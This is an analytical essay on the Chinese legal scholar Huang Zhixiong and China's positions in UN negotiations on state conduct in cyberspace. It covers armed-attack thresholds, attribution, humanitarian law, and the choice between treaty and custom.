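# Huang Zhixiong on China's positions in the UN talks on cyber norms

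## Huang Zhixiong and the UN talks on state conduct in cyberspace

Huang Zhixiong (黄志雄) is a professor of international law at Wuhan University. Since the early 2010s he has written about who gets to make the rules for cyberspace and which rules apply when a government spies on foreign networks, disrupts them or defends its own. He holds that states should apply existing law cautiously and evenly, that new rules should come by treaty, and that state sovereignty underlies both. Much of this is close to what China's government has argued at the United Nations.

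The UN talks predate Huang's writing. Gavrilovic, Grottola and colleagues (2025), in *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations at the United Nations*, trace them to 1998, when Russia submitted a draft resolution on information security to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee for disarmament and international security. From 2004, the talks took place in a series of small expert panels, each called a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019, an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), open to any member state, was added alongside them. A permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, took over in 2026.

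### A scholar with official ties

Huang earned three degrees at Wuhan University, the last in 2002, and has taught there since. He began in trade law, with a doctoral thesis on development issues in the World Trade Organization, and spent 2010–11 at Harvard Law School as a Fulbright scholar. His undated faculty profile, Wuhan University's *Public International Law*, lists him as Luojia Chair Professor and deputy director of the university's Institute of International Law. The most recent dated source, China Daily (2024), described him that September as a professor at the institute, vice dean of the Law School and director of the university's Institute for Cyberspace Governance.

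His best-documented role abroad was in the Tallinn Manual, a study by international experts of how existing law applies to cyber operations. A NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia sponsored it. The first edition (2013) dealt mainly with the use of force and the conduct of war, and the second (2017) added the law of peacetime. Huang (2016) identified himself as one of the 20 experts then drafting the second edition in a footnote to his main article on the subject, *国际法在网络空间的适用* ("The application of international law in cyberspace"). He was also a critic of the manual. At the centre's conference in May 2015, he gave a talk on the first edition's treatment of force, titled "Countering Cyber Warfare with a War on Cyber Warfare?", according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Made a Trip to Estonia for Academic Exchange*. He later translated all 600 pages of the second edition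 into Chinese, according to the University of Exeter's *Leading Chinese professor visits Exeter Law School* (2018).

Chinese officials have often called on him. On the government's recommendation, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), an intergovernmental body that advises its members on international law, elected him special rapporteur of its working group on cyberspace, making him the first Chinese person to hold the post. Wuhan University's announcement, *Chinese Expert was Elected the Special Rapporteur of AALCO Cyberspace International Law*, also covers his remarks at a UN crime commission session in late May 2016, so the election was at about that time. Later that year, according to Wu's *Professor Huang Zhixiong Participated in Drafting Wuzhen Report on World Internet Development*, unnamed "relevant departments" invited him to help draft the main report of China's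 World Internet Conference, and he joined a dialogue between a Chinese state academy and the Brookings Institution as one of China's "core experts".

The closest contact on record is a briefing on 30 March 2017. The International Cooperation Bureau of China's internet regulator, whose main tasks include making international cyber rules, invited Huang to explain the new Tallinn Manual and how China might respond to it. Nearly 30 officials, including the bureau's director, listened and asked questions for almost three hours, according to Wuhan University's *Professor Huang Zhixiong made a special report for the International Cooperation Bureau* (2018).

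Huang is nonetheless a scholar, not a spokesman. The government recommends him for posts and asks his advice, but he publishes under his own name, and his articles do not commit China to anything. The 2016 article reads as the work of an adviser. In it, Huang urges China to "enhance its power of discourse and influence" by taking part in rule-making. He also points out weaknesses in China's position, which foreign ministries do not usually do in print when discussing their own doctrine. China had drawn wide attention to cyber sovereignty, he wrote, but the idea's theoretical basis, its content and the criteria for applying it all still needed research.

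### Who sits in the groups, and how they decide

A GGE had few seats. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs suggested states, and the Secretary-General chose among them, considering geographical and political balance, a state's interest in the subject and how often it had served before. The American Society of International Law's *Responsible State Behavior in Cyberspace* notes that the last GGE had 25 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, and that the experts met behind closed doors. The OEWG deliberated in public, and any state could speak or submit a paper. Non-governmental organisations without UN consultative status could observe only if no state objected.

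Both kinds of group adopted reports by consensus, without a vote, so any one member could block a text. Negotiators therefore reused sentences that had passed before, which is why the legal part of the 2025 report consists largely of quotations from earlier reports. They also left out whatever any member refused to accept. In March 2021 the chair of the first OEWG, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, put the disputed material into a separate summary on his own responsibility. States could join the consensus and still file a statement of their own position.

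States also disagreed about procedure. According to Gavrilovic and colleagues, Russia proposed in June 2021 that the second OEWG drop the consensus requirement for organisational matters. The new chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, kept the requirement for all decisions, and no state objected. The General Assembly, by contrast, can decide by majority.

Neither group's reports are legally binding. The Assembly can endorse a report, and in resolution 70/237 the member states agreed by consensus to be guided by the 2015 GGE report, but that is a political commitment. ASIL still considers the normative influence of the GGE reports significant. Where a report restates a duty that states already have, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, the Charter makes that duty binding.

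### Norm, treaty, custom

In 2015 the experts wrote that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts committed with information technology. The same sentence can have three different legal statuses. In the 2015 report, it is a voluntary norm of responsible state behaviour. Other governments expect states to follow it and can criticise a state that ignores it, but the norm alone gives a victim no legal claim. In paragraph 25 of the first OEWG's report, states agreed that such norms do not replace or alter "States' obligations or rights under international law".

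If states wrote the sentence into a treaty, it would bind only the states that joined, in the wording they had negotiated. The UN Charter is a treaty, and almost every state is a party to it.

Customary international law arises when states generally follow a practice because they regard it as a legal duty, a conviction that lawyers call *opinio juris*. A customary rule binds all states, even those that have signed nothing, except any that persistently objected while it was forming. Huang points out that no fixed number of states has to take part. The existence of a customary rule is therefore easier to dispute than the text of a treaty. One example is due diligence, a state's duty to keep its territory from harmful use. Some governments and scholars hold that it is already custom, while others treat it only as the voluntary norm of 2015.

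The positions states publish are one way to tell what they regard as law. Khotcholava (2026) reports in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* that by October 2026 only 37 states had published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace. That is fewer than one in five UN members, a narrow base for any claim about what states generally believe the law to be.

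### What states agreed, 2013–2026

| Years | Body | Members | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | GGE | 15 | Report of June 2013 (A/68/98) |
| 2014–15 | GGE | 20 | Report of July 2015 (A/70/174) |
| 2016–17 | GGE | 25 | No report |
| 2019–21 | First OEWG | Open to all member states | Report of March 2021 (A/75/816) |
| 2019–21 | GGE | 25 | Report of May 2021 (A/76/135) |
| 2021–25 | Second OEWG | Open to all member states | Final report of July 2025 (A/80/257) |
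| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | Open to all member states | First plenary, July 2026 |

In paragraph 19 of the 2013 report, the experts agreed that international law, the UN Charter in particular, "is applicable and is essential to maintaining peace and stability". They did not agree on how it applies. In paragraph 16 they left that question for further study and added that states could develop more norms over time. Governments that think existing law is enough can cite paragraph 19, while Huang uses paragraph 16 to argue that new rules were part of the agreement from the start.

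The experts added some detail in their 2015 report. Paragraph 13 lists the voluntary norms, which Huang counts as ten and later UN reports count as eleven. Besides the norm on territory, they include norms against damaging another state's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, on helping a state whose infrastructure is under attack, and on keeping the supply chain for technology products secure. Paragraph 28 makes six points about law. The report affirms sovereign equality and mentions the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. These four principles belong to international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, but the experts described them only as established legal principles.

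Despite that caution, the 2016–17 round broke down over what a state may do in response to a cyberattack. The experts could not agree on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires an armed attack, or on countermeasures, the otherwise unlawful steps a state may take against another state that has wronged it. ASIL also lists humanitarian law among the disputes.

In 2018 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions. One, from the United States, set up another GGE. The other, from Russia, created the OEWG and set out a list of 13 rules, norms and principles alongside the 11 norms the Assembly had already endorsed. The two groups worked in parallel for two years on nearly the same agenda.

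The OEWG finished first, on 12 March 2021. Its report, the United Nations' *从国际安全角度看信息和电信领域的发展* (2021) in the official Chinese version, extended to all member states a formula that a small group of experts had agreed in 2013. Paragraph 34 reaffirms that international law, especially the Charter, applies and is indispensable. Paragraph 29 adds that states can write new norms while carrying out the old ones. The agreed text does not mention humanitarian law. ASIL notes that China, Cuba and Belarus had opposed applying it for fear of legitimising the militarisation of cyberspace. The report mentions a binding instrument only once, in paragraph 80, among proposals that not all states had accepted.

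The GGE went further in May. In paragraph 71(f), its 25 experts named humanitarian law for the first time, noted that it applies only in armed conflict, and called for more study of how and when its principles apply. They insisted that recalling these principles does not legitimise or encourage conflict, which answers the objection raised in the OEWG. China had an expert in the group and joined the consensus. The experts also confirmed that sovereignty applies to states' use of information technology and to their jurisdiction over the infrastructure on their territory (71(b)), and that the ban on intervening in another state's internal affairs covers digital means (71(c)). They kept due diligence as an expectation that a state will take "reasonable steps within its capacity" to end harmful activity on its soil.

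In December 2021 the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports and left the second OEWG as the only track. The group held eleven sessions. States made 3,210 statements in them, according to Dominioni and Persi Paoli's *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (2026). The group produced considerable practical results, including a worldwide directory of contact points for use in an incident, but only modest legal ones.

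In the final report, the United Nations' *从国际安全角度看信息和电信领域的发展* (2025), again cited in the official Chinese version, states repeated that international law applies (paragraph 39 of its annex) and that norms do not change legal rights and duties (paragraph 33). In paragraph 36(d), they left open the possibility of new norms. In paragraph 43(e), they noted the possibility of drafting further binding obligations, where appropriate, and recorded that they had discussed whether existing law has gaps. The report addresses humanitarian law mainly by quoting the GGE's 2021 paragraph. Dominioni and Persi Paoli found states still divided on how sovereignty, non-intervention, the ban on force, due diligence and humanitarian law work in practice.

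States did agree to continue the talks in the Global Mechanism, which runs in five-year cycles of two two-year periods of work and a year of review. It holds a plenary session every year and has two thematic groups, one general and one for capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack the skills or institutions to take part. China submitted a position paper at the first plenary, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. In the paper, China adds "digital sovereignty" to its earlier principle of cyber sovereignty and asks states to update the international rules, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026).

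## Which existing law applies, and how: his case for caution

Huang accepts that existing law applies to cyberspace. In his 2016 article, he welcomes the 2013 consensus and adds his own reasons. He writes that the internet has become the main carrier of news and opinion, so it would be hard to argue that human rights rules on free expression do not apply there. He also notes that both sides in the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia suffered cyberattacks on military and non-military targets, and he sees no good reason to exempt such attacks from humanitarian law.

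Huang argues that Western governments and scholars have been selective about which international law they emphasise in cyberspace. The United States listed basic freedoms, privacy and the right of self-defence among the principles in its 2011 cyberspace strategy. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, spoke in 2012 mainly about the use of force. The European Union put fundamental rights first in its 2013 strategy, and the first Tallinn Manual dealt mostly with war. In Huang's view, they said much less about sovereignty, non-intervention and the ban on force, which are the foundations of the UN Charter. Self-defence is only an exception to the ban on force, and he thinks they emphasised it at the expense of the ban. He thinks Western governments favour free-expression law because it helps them criticise how China and others regulate the internet, and self-defence because it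 gives them a legal basis for military action of their own.

Huang's criticism of Western priorities fits the speeches and strategies better than the law agreed at the UN, which was more balanced. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) recounts that the 2013 experts recognised both state sovereignty and human rights, and that the 2015 experts also listed non-intervention and the ban on force. American and British experts joined both reports.

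Huang recommends restraint for now because states know little about how cyber operations work as acts of state, and there are few real cases and little consensus. He thinks states should not stretch existing rules and should settle disputed meanings by consulting one another as equals.

### The charge of double standards

Huang's first example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010. Many people regard it as the closest thing yet to real cyber war. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had launched it together. If that report is right, a government that warned loudly of foreign cyberattacks had itself helped carry out the most serious one. His second example is the surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed in 2013.

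The third is the US indictment of five Chinese soldiers in May 2014 for stealing trade secrets from American companies. China denied that they had done so. The US government said that states must not commit economic espionage, but that international law does not regulate other spying. Huang finds no basis for this distinction in existing law, and accuses American officials and think tanks of twisting the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property to create one.

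These examples are evidence about motives. If a government breaks a rule, or invokes it only against others, that does not show that the rule is wrong or that the government has misread it. The espionage example is the most relevant to the legal question, because if the law does not distinguish between kinds of spying, American and Chinese spying are either both lawful or both unlawful.

Huang extends the charge to the scholars behind the Tallinn Manual, but his evidence here is weaker. He writes that Stuxnet plainly met the Manual's own standard for an armed attack, and that the authors expressly refused to call it one because that would have hurt the United States. But according to his own footnote, the authors put their disagreement on record. They noted that no cyber incident had yet won international agreement as an armed attack, and some of them thought Stuxnet had reached the threshold.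 The Washington Times (2013) reported when the Manual came out that they unanimously considered Stuxnet an act of force, and that it was likely illegal. They would hardly have agreed on that if they had been trying to protect the United States.

Huang's membership in the Tallinn group of experts does not commit him to these passages. Schmitt writes in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that the second edition's rules on force and armed conflict still reflect the views of the first group of experts. Huang's group was responsible only for the law of peacetime.

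### When damage amounts to an armed attack

The International Court of Justice held in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States, that the "scale and effects" of an operation decide whether it is an armed attack, the condition for self-defence. The Tallinn experts applied this test to cyber operations. The court had also said that the Charter's rules on force apply whatever weapon a state uses, so the experts reasoned that malware that causes the same damage as a bomb should be treated the same way. They used the same test for the lower threshold, a "use of force", which the Charter bans but which does not always justify force in return.

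Huang objects that acts other than force can cause the same damage. A state upstream might release poison into a river, killing people and ruining forests and farmland in the state downstream. One state's economic sanctions might bring hunger and economic turmoil to another. The results resemble those of a military strike, yet states do not treat either act as an armed attack, and either may even be lawful. Damage on that scale is therefore necessary for an armed attack but not sufficient. He concludes that the test misleads outside traditional military operations.

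The experts had an answer to the sanctions example. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, lists in *Taming the Lawless Void* (2020) the factors they expected states to weigh when an operation causes no physical damage or injury. Besides severity, these include:

- directness, or how closely the harm follows from the act;
- military character;
- state involvement;
- presumptive legality, or whether the act is of a kind that international law generally permits.

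Sanctions score low on most of these factors. They lead to hunger only through a long chain of causes, they involve no armed forces, and economic pressure is lawful unless a particular rule forbids it.

The river is a harder case, because the experts counted operations that injure people or destroy things as force on their effects alone, without applying those factors. But Huang does not say why the upstream state released the poison. Few would call the deaths an armed attack if a factory had discharged waste, but a government that poisoned the water to kill people downstream would struggle to persuade anyone that it had not used force. The example shows that some condition besides effects is needed, most plausibly a hostile purpose, but not that this condition has to be a traditional military setting. If a military setting were required, a state could wreck a power station with malware without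 committing an armed attack.

His examples thus refute a test based only on effects, but not the experts' whole approach. His view of Stuxnet is also unclear. He faults the experts for not applying their standard to it, but he rejects that standard as incomplete and never says whether Stuxnet was an armed attack under his own standard.

His worry about a falling threshold has held up better. In 2016 he accused Western states and scholars of treating purely non-physical losses as a possible armed attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* notes that only some of the Manual's experts took that view, and only for severe effects on critical infrastructure. Governments have since gone further. *Taming the Lawless Void* quotes the French position of 2019, under which a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it caused "considerable physical or economic damage". The Netherlands did not rule out that a very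 serious financial impact might amount to a use of force, which is a lower threshold than an armed attack. The sanctions example is much stronger against the French position, because France would have to explain why economic ruin justifies self-defence when malware causes it but not when an embargo does.

States did not settle the question of self-defence in the second OEWG. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, some affirmed a right of self-defence against a cyber operation that amounts to an armed attack, while Russia, Cuba and Syria urged extreme caution and doubted that states agree any cyber operation could amount to one.

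### Whose attack was it?

Before a state can hold another responsible for a cyberattack, it must establish that the attack was the other state's act, a step lawyers call attribution. In a 2014 article in the same journal, Huang defends the existing rules on attribution, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its own organs do, even when they exceed their orders. It is not responsible for what private people do unless they act on its instructions or under its direction or control, or unless it later adopts their conduct as its own.

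Most cyberattacks come from private hackers, who are good at hiding. Several Western scholars had therefore proposed looser standards for attributing attacks to states, beginning with the meaning of "control". In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required a state to have *effective control* of the particular operation. The United States had financed, trained and armed the Nicaraguan rebels and helped choose their targets, but the court found that this was not enough to make their violations American acts. In 1999 the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted *overall control*, which a state can have by arming and financing an organised group and helping to plan its military activity. Some scholars wanted to apply this standard to hackers.

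Huang replies that the tribunal was deciding whether a war was international. In 2007, the International Court of Justice reaffirmed effective control as the test for state responsibility. Huang also notes that the tribunal kept the stricter standard for individuals and loosely organised groups. Most hackers fall into those categories, so the looser standard would apply to few of them anyway.

A second proposal, "imputed responsibility", would treat a state that failed to stop hackers on its soil as the attacker. Huang accepts that such a state may have breached its duty of due diligence, but he holds it responsible for that failure, not for the attack. If a private group in state A mounts an armed attack on state B, and A negligently fails to prevent it, B can hold A responsible for the negligence. Imputing the attack to A would allow B to use force against A in self-defence. Supporters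 cite the war against the Taliban after 11 September 2001, which Huang considers too exceptional to serve as a precedent.

The most radical proposal would blame a state simply because an attack came from its territory or its citizens. Huang's counterexample is the 2007 attack on Estonia, which used about 85,000 computers in 178 countries. Hackers had hijacked most of the computers without their owners' knowledge. He cites the Tallinn Manual, which also holds that the location of the act or the hackers does not settle who is responsible.

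Under the strict standard, a government can pay and equip hackers, leave the individual operations to them and escape responsibility. Scott Shackelford, an American scholar whom Huang quotes, warned that even victims of the gravest attacks might then find no justice. Huang answers that the difficulty is finding the facts, and that states should overcome it through trust, good-faith cooperation and better technology. That helps little when the victim needs cooperation from the state it suspects. Huang is open about China's stake, calling the country the main "imaginary enemy" of the Western proposals, but the court's judgments support his position.

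Unlike some of China's partners, he has confidence in the 2001 rules. In the second OEWG, Gronke and Steinbrecher report, Australia, Singapore and the European Union relied on existing customary law for attribution, while Russia and Iran argued that only a new treaty could hold states accountable. China took the narrower position in the first session that it was too early to discuss countermeasures while attribution and state responsibility remained unsettled.

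### The laws of war

Huang has moved further from his government on humanitarian law. China's delegate told AALCO's 2019 annual session that "no cyber wars shall be permitted" and that states should be very prudent about discussing humanitarian law without any state practice to go on. The delegate added that developing countries would be at a disadvantage in shaping such rules. In *China's Positions on International Rules-making in Cyberspace* (October 2021), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accepted that the UN Charter's principles apply online but asked states to handle the law of armed conflict and the law on resorting to force "with prudence", so that cyberspace would not become a new battlefield.

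In 2016 Huang was between the two positions. He saw no good reason to exempt cyber war from humanitarian law, but he doubted that most cyberattacks could distinguish military from civilian targets or stay within bounds, and he wanted states to clarify whether and how the law applied. Huang and Ying Yaohui argue more firmly in a later paper, *The application of the principle of distinction in the cyber context* (*International Review of the Red Cross*), that distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at military targets, is "definitely applicable" online. They see no legal obstacle, suggest that China's reluctance may be "a delaying tactic" while it works out a position, and expect it will eventually have to take one.

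Most of the paper is about how to apply the principle. Members of militias normally qualify as lawful combatants only if they wear a recognisable sign and carry arms openly, but these conditions are of little use when nobody can see who is at the keyboard. Huang and Ying would largely drop them, while keeping the requirements that fighters answer to a responsible command, obey the laws of war and belong to a party to the conflict. Few groups of patriotic hackers would qualify, because their members can usually leave or ignore orders without consequence.

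Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. To find where that begins, Huang and Ying use a seven-step model of cyberattacks developed by the arms maker Lockheed Martin. The attacker may not be able to foresee the damage during the first four steps, from scouting the target to exploiting a weakness in it, but probably can during the last three, from installing the malware to using it. A civilian who only writes malware therefore stays protected, while one who runs it against the enemy probably becomes a lawful target for as long as the operation lasts.

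Huang and Ying also read the list of lawful targets narrowly. Armies and civilians share cables, satellites and servers, so almost everything online has some military use. But an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would also bring a definite military advantage. If a network can simply reroute its traffic, an attack on it may fail the second condition. Most of the Tallinn experts did not count data as an "object" that the law can protect. Huang and Ying would protect at least essential civilian data, since a file should not lose its protection when an office replaces paper with a digital copy.

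The paper uses the Tallinn definition of an attack in wartime, which depends on expected injury or damage. This is compatible with Huang's criticism of "scale and effects", because a broad reading of "armed attack" in the law on self-defence gives states more occasions to use force, while "attack" in humanitarian law triggers the duties that protect civilians. His caution in both areas serves to limit violence, so it does more than repeat China's official line.

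Governments at the UN disagreed over whether to mention this law at all. According to *Taming the Lawless Void*, Russia, China, Cuba and others opposed references to humanitarian law and self-defence in the 2016–17 GGE. Schmitt argues, however, that the same states had signalled their acceptance of both in 2015. Huang and Ying read the 2015 text differently. They consider its mention of distinction as a "legal principle" a compromise for states, presumably including China, that did not want to name humanitarian law directly. If so, China had conceded less in 2015 than Schmitt supposes, and its resistance in 2017 was not a reversal.

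China's call for prudence came five months after the 2021 GGE report and is compatible with it, since the experts had asked for more study of the subject. Before the report came out, Huang and Ying had offered answers to some of the questions it left open.

The second OEWG got little further. Thirteen states, among them Brazil, Senegal and Switzerland, submitted a working paper on humanitarian law in 2024 and updated it in 2025. According to Gronke and Steinbrecher, most states accepted that the law applies in armed conflict, while China pointed to a lack of consensus and repeated its warning about militarisation. Other delegations replied that the law exists to limit harm to civilians and does not make war legitimate. None of the proposed wording entered the second or third progress report, and the only addition to the final report was that states had expressed diverse views.

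China also objects to regional interpretations and wants a "universally-accepted consensus" on such questions, according to EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy. Reluctant states can block additions to the UN texts, but that doesn't stop existing law from applying. China has long been a party to the Geneva Conventions and their first two Additional Protocols, so if Huang and Ying are right, the duty of distinction already binds its forces online.

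## Voluntary norms, custom or treaty: his case for new rules

Huang would rather have states write new rules than stretch old ones to fill gaps in existing law. In the 2016 article, he argues that the law has no rule, or only a vague one, on many important questions about cyberspace. His clearest example is the cyber arms race. Existing arms control treaties were made for other weapons, and he thinks it obvious that states cannot simply transfer them to cyberspace. His other example is humanitarian law, whose reach he then considered unclear. Governments may also classify the same act differently. If a hacker in one country attacks another country, one government may call it a crime, another terrorism and a third an armed attack.

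Many scholars had once favoured special treaties on cybersecurity and cybercrime. From 2011, however, at a series of conferences that Britain launched in London, Western governments argued fairly consistently that existing law was enough. Huang attributes three motives to them: they doubted that a treaty could be enforced, feared that it would help authoritarian governments control the internet, and were content with existing law because they had largely shaped it. The first two are also arguments against a treaty, and Huang does not answer either directly.

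### Why he distrusts custom

Huang thinks Western governments prefer to develop new rules through custom, where the process is less visible, and do not oppose new rules as such. His main example is the 2014 indictment of five Chinese soldiers, which he reads as an attempt to set a precedent for treating economic espionage differently from other spying. If other governments followed, the distinction could eventually become customary law, or enter a treaty through regional trade talks such as those on the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

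In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had already agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to give its companies an advantage. The agreement, which Huang's article does not mention, was a political commitment and created no legal duty. But by making it, China accepted in practice a distinction between commercial and other espionage that Huang says has no basis in law.

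He makes a similar complaint about the Tallinn Manual. Its editor presented the rules as customary law that the experts had adopted unanimously. Huang replies that many of the rules lack enough state practice to count as custom, and that Western experts in effect proposed new rules by transplanting old ones.

Both examples rest on Huang's general argument about how law is made. Because custom requires no fixed number of participants, some states can declare that a rule exists while bypassing others. Huang adds that custom is vaguer than a treaty and more open to influence by great powers. A treaty has a written text and can cover a subject systematically. He notes that states have increasingly put unwritten law into writing since the early twentieth century, and he would give treaties priority in cyberspace too.

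Huang is right about certainty, and his argument about influence has some merit because so few states have published legal positions. A persistent objector can avoid being bound by a new customary rule, but it must object in time and in specific terms, which China has been slow to do on humanitarian law.

Treaties have the opposite weakness, because they do not bind states that stay out. If China joined a treaty on cyber weapons and the United States refused, China would be accepting limits that its main rival had not. Treaties also do not always treat states equally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five states, including China, as nuclear powers and bars all other parties from having nuclear weapons.

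### Europe's own treaty

Huang finds it hard to explain why Europeans, if they share the Western view that cyberspace needs no new treaties, wrote one on cybercrime so early and keep urging other countries to join it. That treaty is the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, concluded in 2001. Its parties must criminalise offences such as hacking and help one another's police investigate them. Its supporters outside Europe include Canada, which recommended it to all UN members.

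The two positions are easier to reconcile than Huang suggests. The Budapest Convention deals with individual criminals and cooperation between police forces, whereas the treaty that Western governments oppose would regulate states' own conduct, so a government can want the first without the second. His example does refute the broader claim that the internet never needs a treaty of its own.

China and its partners have also made regional law. In 2009 the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, then China, Russia and four Central Asian states, concluded an agreement on information security. The dispute is therefore mainly about a worldwide treaty and who would write it. Huang records that Western states wanted the Budapest Convention to become the global standard on cybercrime, while China and Russia wanted a new convention negotiated at the UN.

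### The Code of Conduct

Huang turns to the International Code of Conduct for Information Security for rules on state conduct. China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent it to the General Assembly in September 2011, and Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan later joined them. China's foreign ministry published the first version in English as *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (2011). The six sponsors submitted a revision with a letter to the Secretary-General. The United Nations' official Chinese version of the letter is *2015年1月9日中国、哈萨克斯坦、吉尔吉斯斯坦、俄罗斯联邦、塔吉克斯坦和乌兹别克斯坦常驻联合国代表给秘书长的信* (2015). Both versions of the code are voluntary and open to all states. The table gives the pledges, with clause numbers.

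| Subject | 2011 | 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic principles | 1. Comply with the UN Charter; respect sovereignty, human rights and the diversity of social systems | 1. Essentially the same |
| Hostile use | 2. No hostile acts, aggression or threats to peace; no spread of "information weapons" | 2. No activities contrary to international peace and security |
| Interference | None | 3. No use of networks to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their stability |
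| Crime and content | 3. Cooperate against crime and terrorism; curb information that incites terrorism, secessionism or extremism, or undermines other countries' stability or "spiritual and cultural environment" | 4. Cooperate against crime, terrorism and the spread of material that promotes terrorism, separatism or extremism, or incites ethnic, racial or religious hostility |
| Supply chains | 4. Keep them secure; prevent other states from using their advantages to weaken a country's independent control of its technology | 5. Similar, with products, services and networks added to the list of advantages |
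| Protection | 5. States may and must protect their information space and critical infrastructure | 6. Essentially the same |
| Free expression | 6. Respect the freedom to seek, acquire and spread information, subject to national law | 7. Same rights online as offline; limits only if set by law and necessary for others' rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals |
| Running the internet | 7. Multilateral, transparent and democratic international management | 8. Similar, with an equal role for all governments |
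| Business and society | 8. Lead companies and the rest of society to understand their part in security | 9. Similar, with full cooperation with companies and civil society |
| Confidence-building | None | 10. Practical steps to reduce misunderstanding, such as voluntary exchanges about national strategies |
| Developing countries | 9. Help them build skills and close the digital divide | 11. Similar, with financial and technical aid |
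| Cooperation | 10. Strengthen it, and promote the UN's role in forming norms | 12. Similar, but the UN is to promote legal norms |
| Disputes | 11. Settle them peacefully, without force or threats of force | 13. Essentially the same |

Huang writes that these proposals deserve attention and should become the basis of future law in cyberspace. He cites the 2015 revision in a footnote and notes that the Code has no legal force, but his summary follows the 2011 wording, including the reference to other countries' spiritual and cultural environment and the condition that users comply with national law. He does not mention that the sponsors had already dropped both.

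The 2015 revision also fits his case for new law less well than the 2011 version. In 2011 the sponsors pledged not to spread information weapons, which at least touched on the arms race, but they dropped that pledge in 2015. Neither version limits developing or holding such weapons, so a treaty based on the revised Code would not fill the gap Huang names first.

The sharpest criticism of the Code concerns free speech. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argues in *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* that the sponsors wanted international approval for the control they already exercised over the internet at home. It traces the Code to Russian proposals of 1999 and to agreements within the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose members treat information itself as a possible threat to security. The 2011 clause on free expression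 was easy to criticize because it let a government restrict speech simply by passing a law.

In 2015 the sponsors replaced that condition with the limits in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on freedom of expression. Citizen Lab objects that the sponsors dwell on the permitted restrictions and leave out the UN Human Rights Committee's narrow reading of them. The committee says a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and must not be so broad that it defeats the right. Citizen Lab also notes that the Code does not mention privacy, although Snowden's disclosures had put surveillance high on the UN's agenda.

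The new clause is still an improvement. It includes the covenant's requirement of necessity, and a voluntary code could not release any state from the covenant. The clause on crime and content is more troubling, because states promise to cooperate against material that promotes "separatism" or "extremism", and the Code defines neither word. A government could ask others to help suppress a peaceful campaign for autonomy, and they would have no clear ground in the Code for refusing. Huang accepts that human rights law protects expression online, but he does not explain how this clause would be compatible with that law.

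### Could anyone check compliance?

Inspectors can count missiles, but malware is much harder to find because a government can copy it in seconds, store it almost anywhere and describe it as a tool for testing its own defences. Even after an attack, the victim may be unable to prove who was responsible without revealing intelligence sources. Britain told the UN in May 2014 that it did not expect comprehensive treaties or codes of conduct to improve cybersecurity. *From Cyber Norms to Cyber Rules* (Mačák, 2017) quotes this reply and Estonia's view that negotiations on the Code would be premature.

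This objection is strong against a ban on possessing cyber weapons, but weaker against a ban on using them in certain ways, such as against power grids, because the victim would usually notice the damage. Attribution would still be hard, but no harder than it is under existing law and the voluntary norms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is also a precedent for an arms control treaty without inspections. Most states have joined it, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after doing so.

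Opponents of a treaty also object that states do not follow the rules they already have. Canada, Germany, Estonia, Poland and the United States argued in the second OEWG that this was the real problem, according to Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*. Huang's own examples strengthen the objection. If the United States helped attack Iran's centrifuges despite the UN Charter's ban on force, it is not obvious why a second treaty would have stopped it. His best reply is that the Charter does not mention malware and that a precise text would leave less room for excuses. Such a text would make violations easier to name, but it would not necessarily make them less common.

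China later offered part of an answer on attribution. At the OEWG's tenth session in early 2025, the head of its delegation, Wang Lei, proposed an "authoritative and impartial" UN mechanism for states to cooperate on attribution. Wang does not explain in *Remarks by Mr. Wang Lei, Head of Chinese Delegation* (2025) who would sit on it or how it would obtain evidence from a suspected state.

### Steps on the way to a treaty

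Huang argues that states should write new rules when the time is right, after thorough preparation and with the UN as the main channel. He does not call for an immediate treaty. He welcomes the voluntary norms of 2015 as important progress, but counts ten of them instead of eleven. He does not list them, so it is unclear which one he left out or merged with another.

As a next step, he proposes that the General Assembly adopt a declaration of principles on conduct in cyberspace after wide consultation. The declaration would not bind states, but it could serve as a basis for a treaty. Space law developed this way. The Assembly adopted a declaration of principles in 1963, and states turned much of it into the Outer Space Treaty four years later. But both superpowers wanted that treaty, and no comparable consensus exists on cyberspace.

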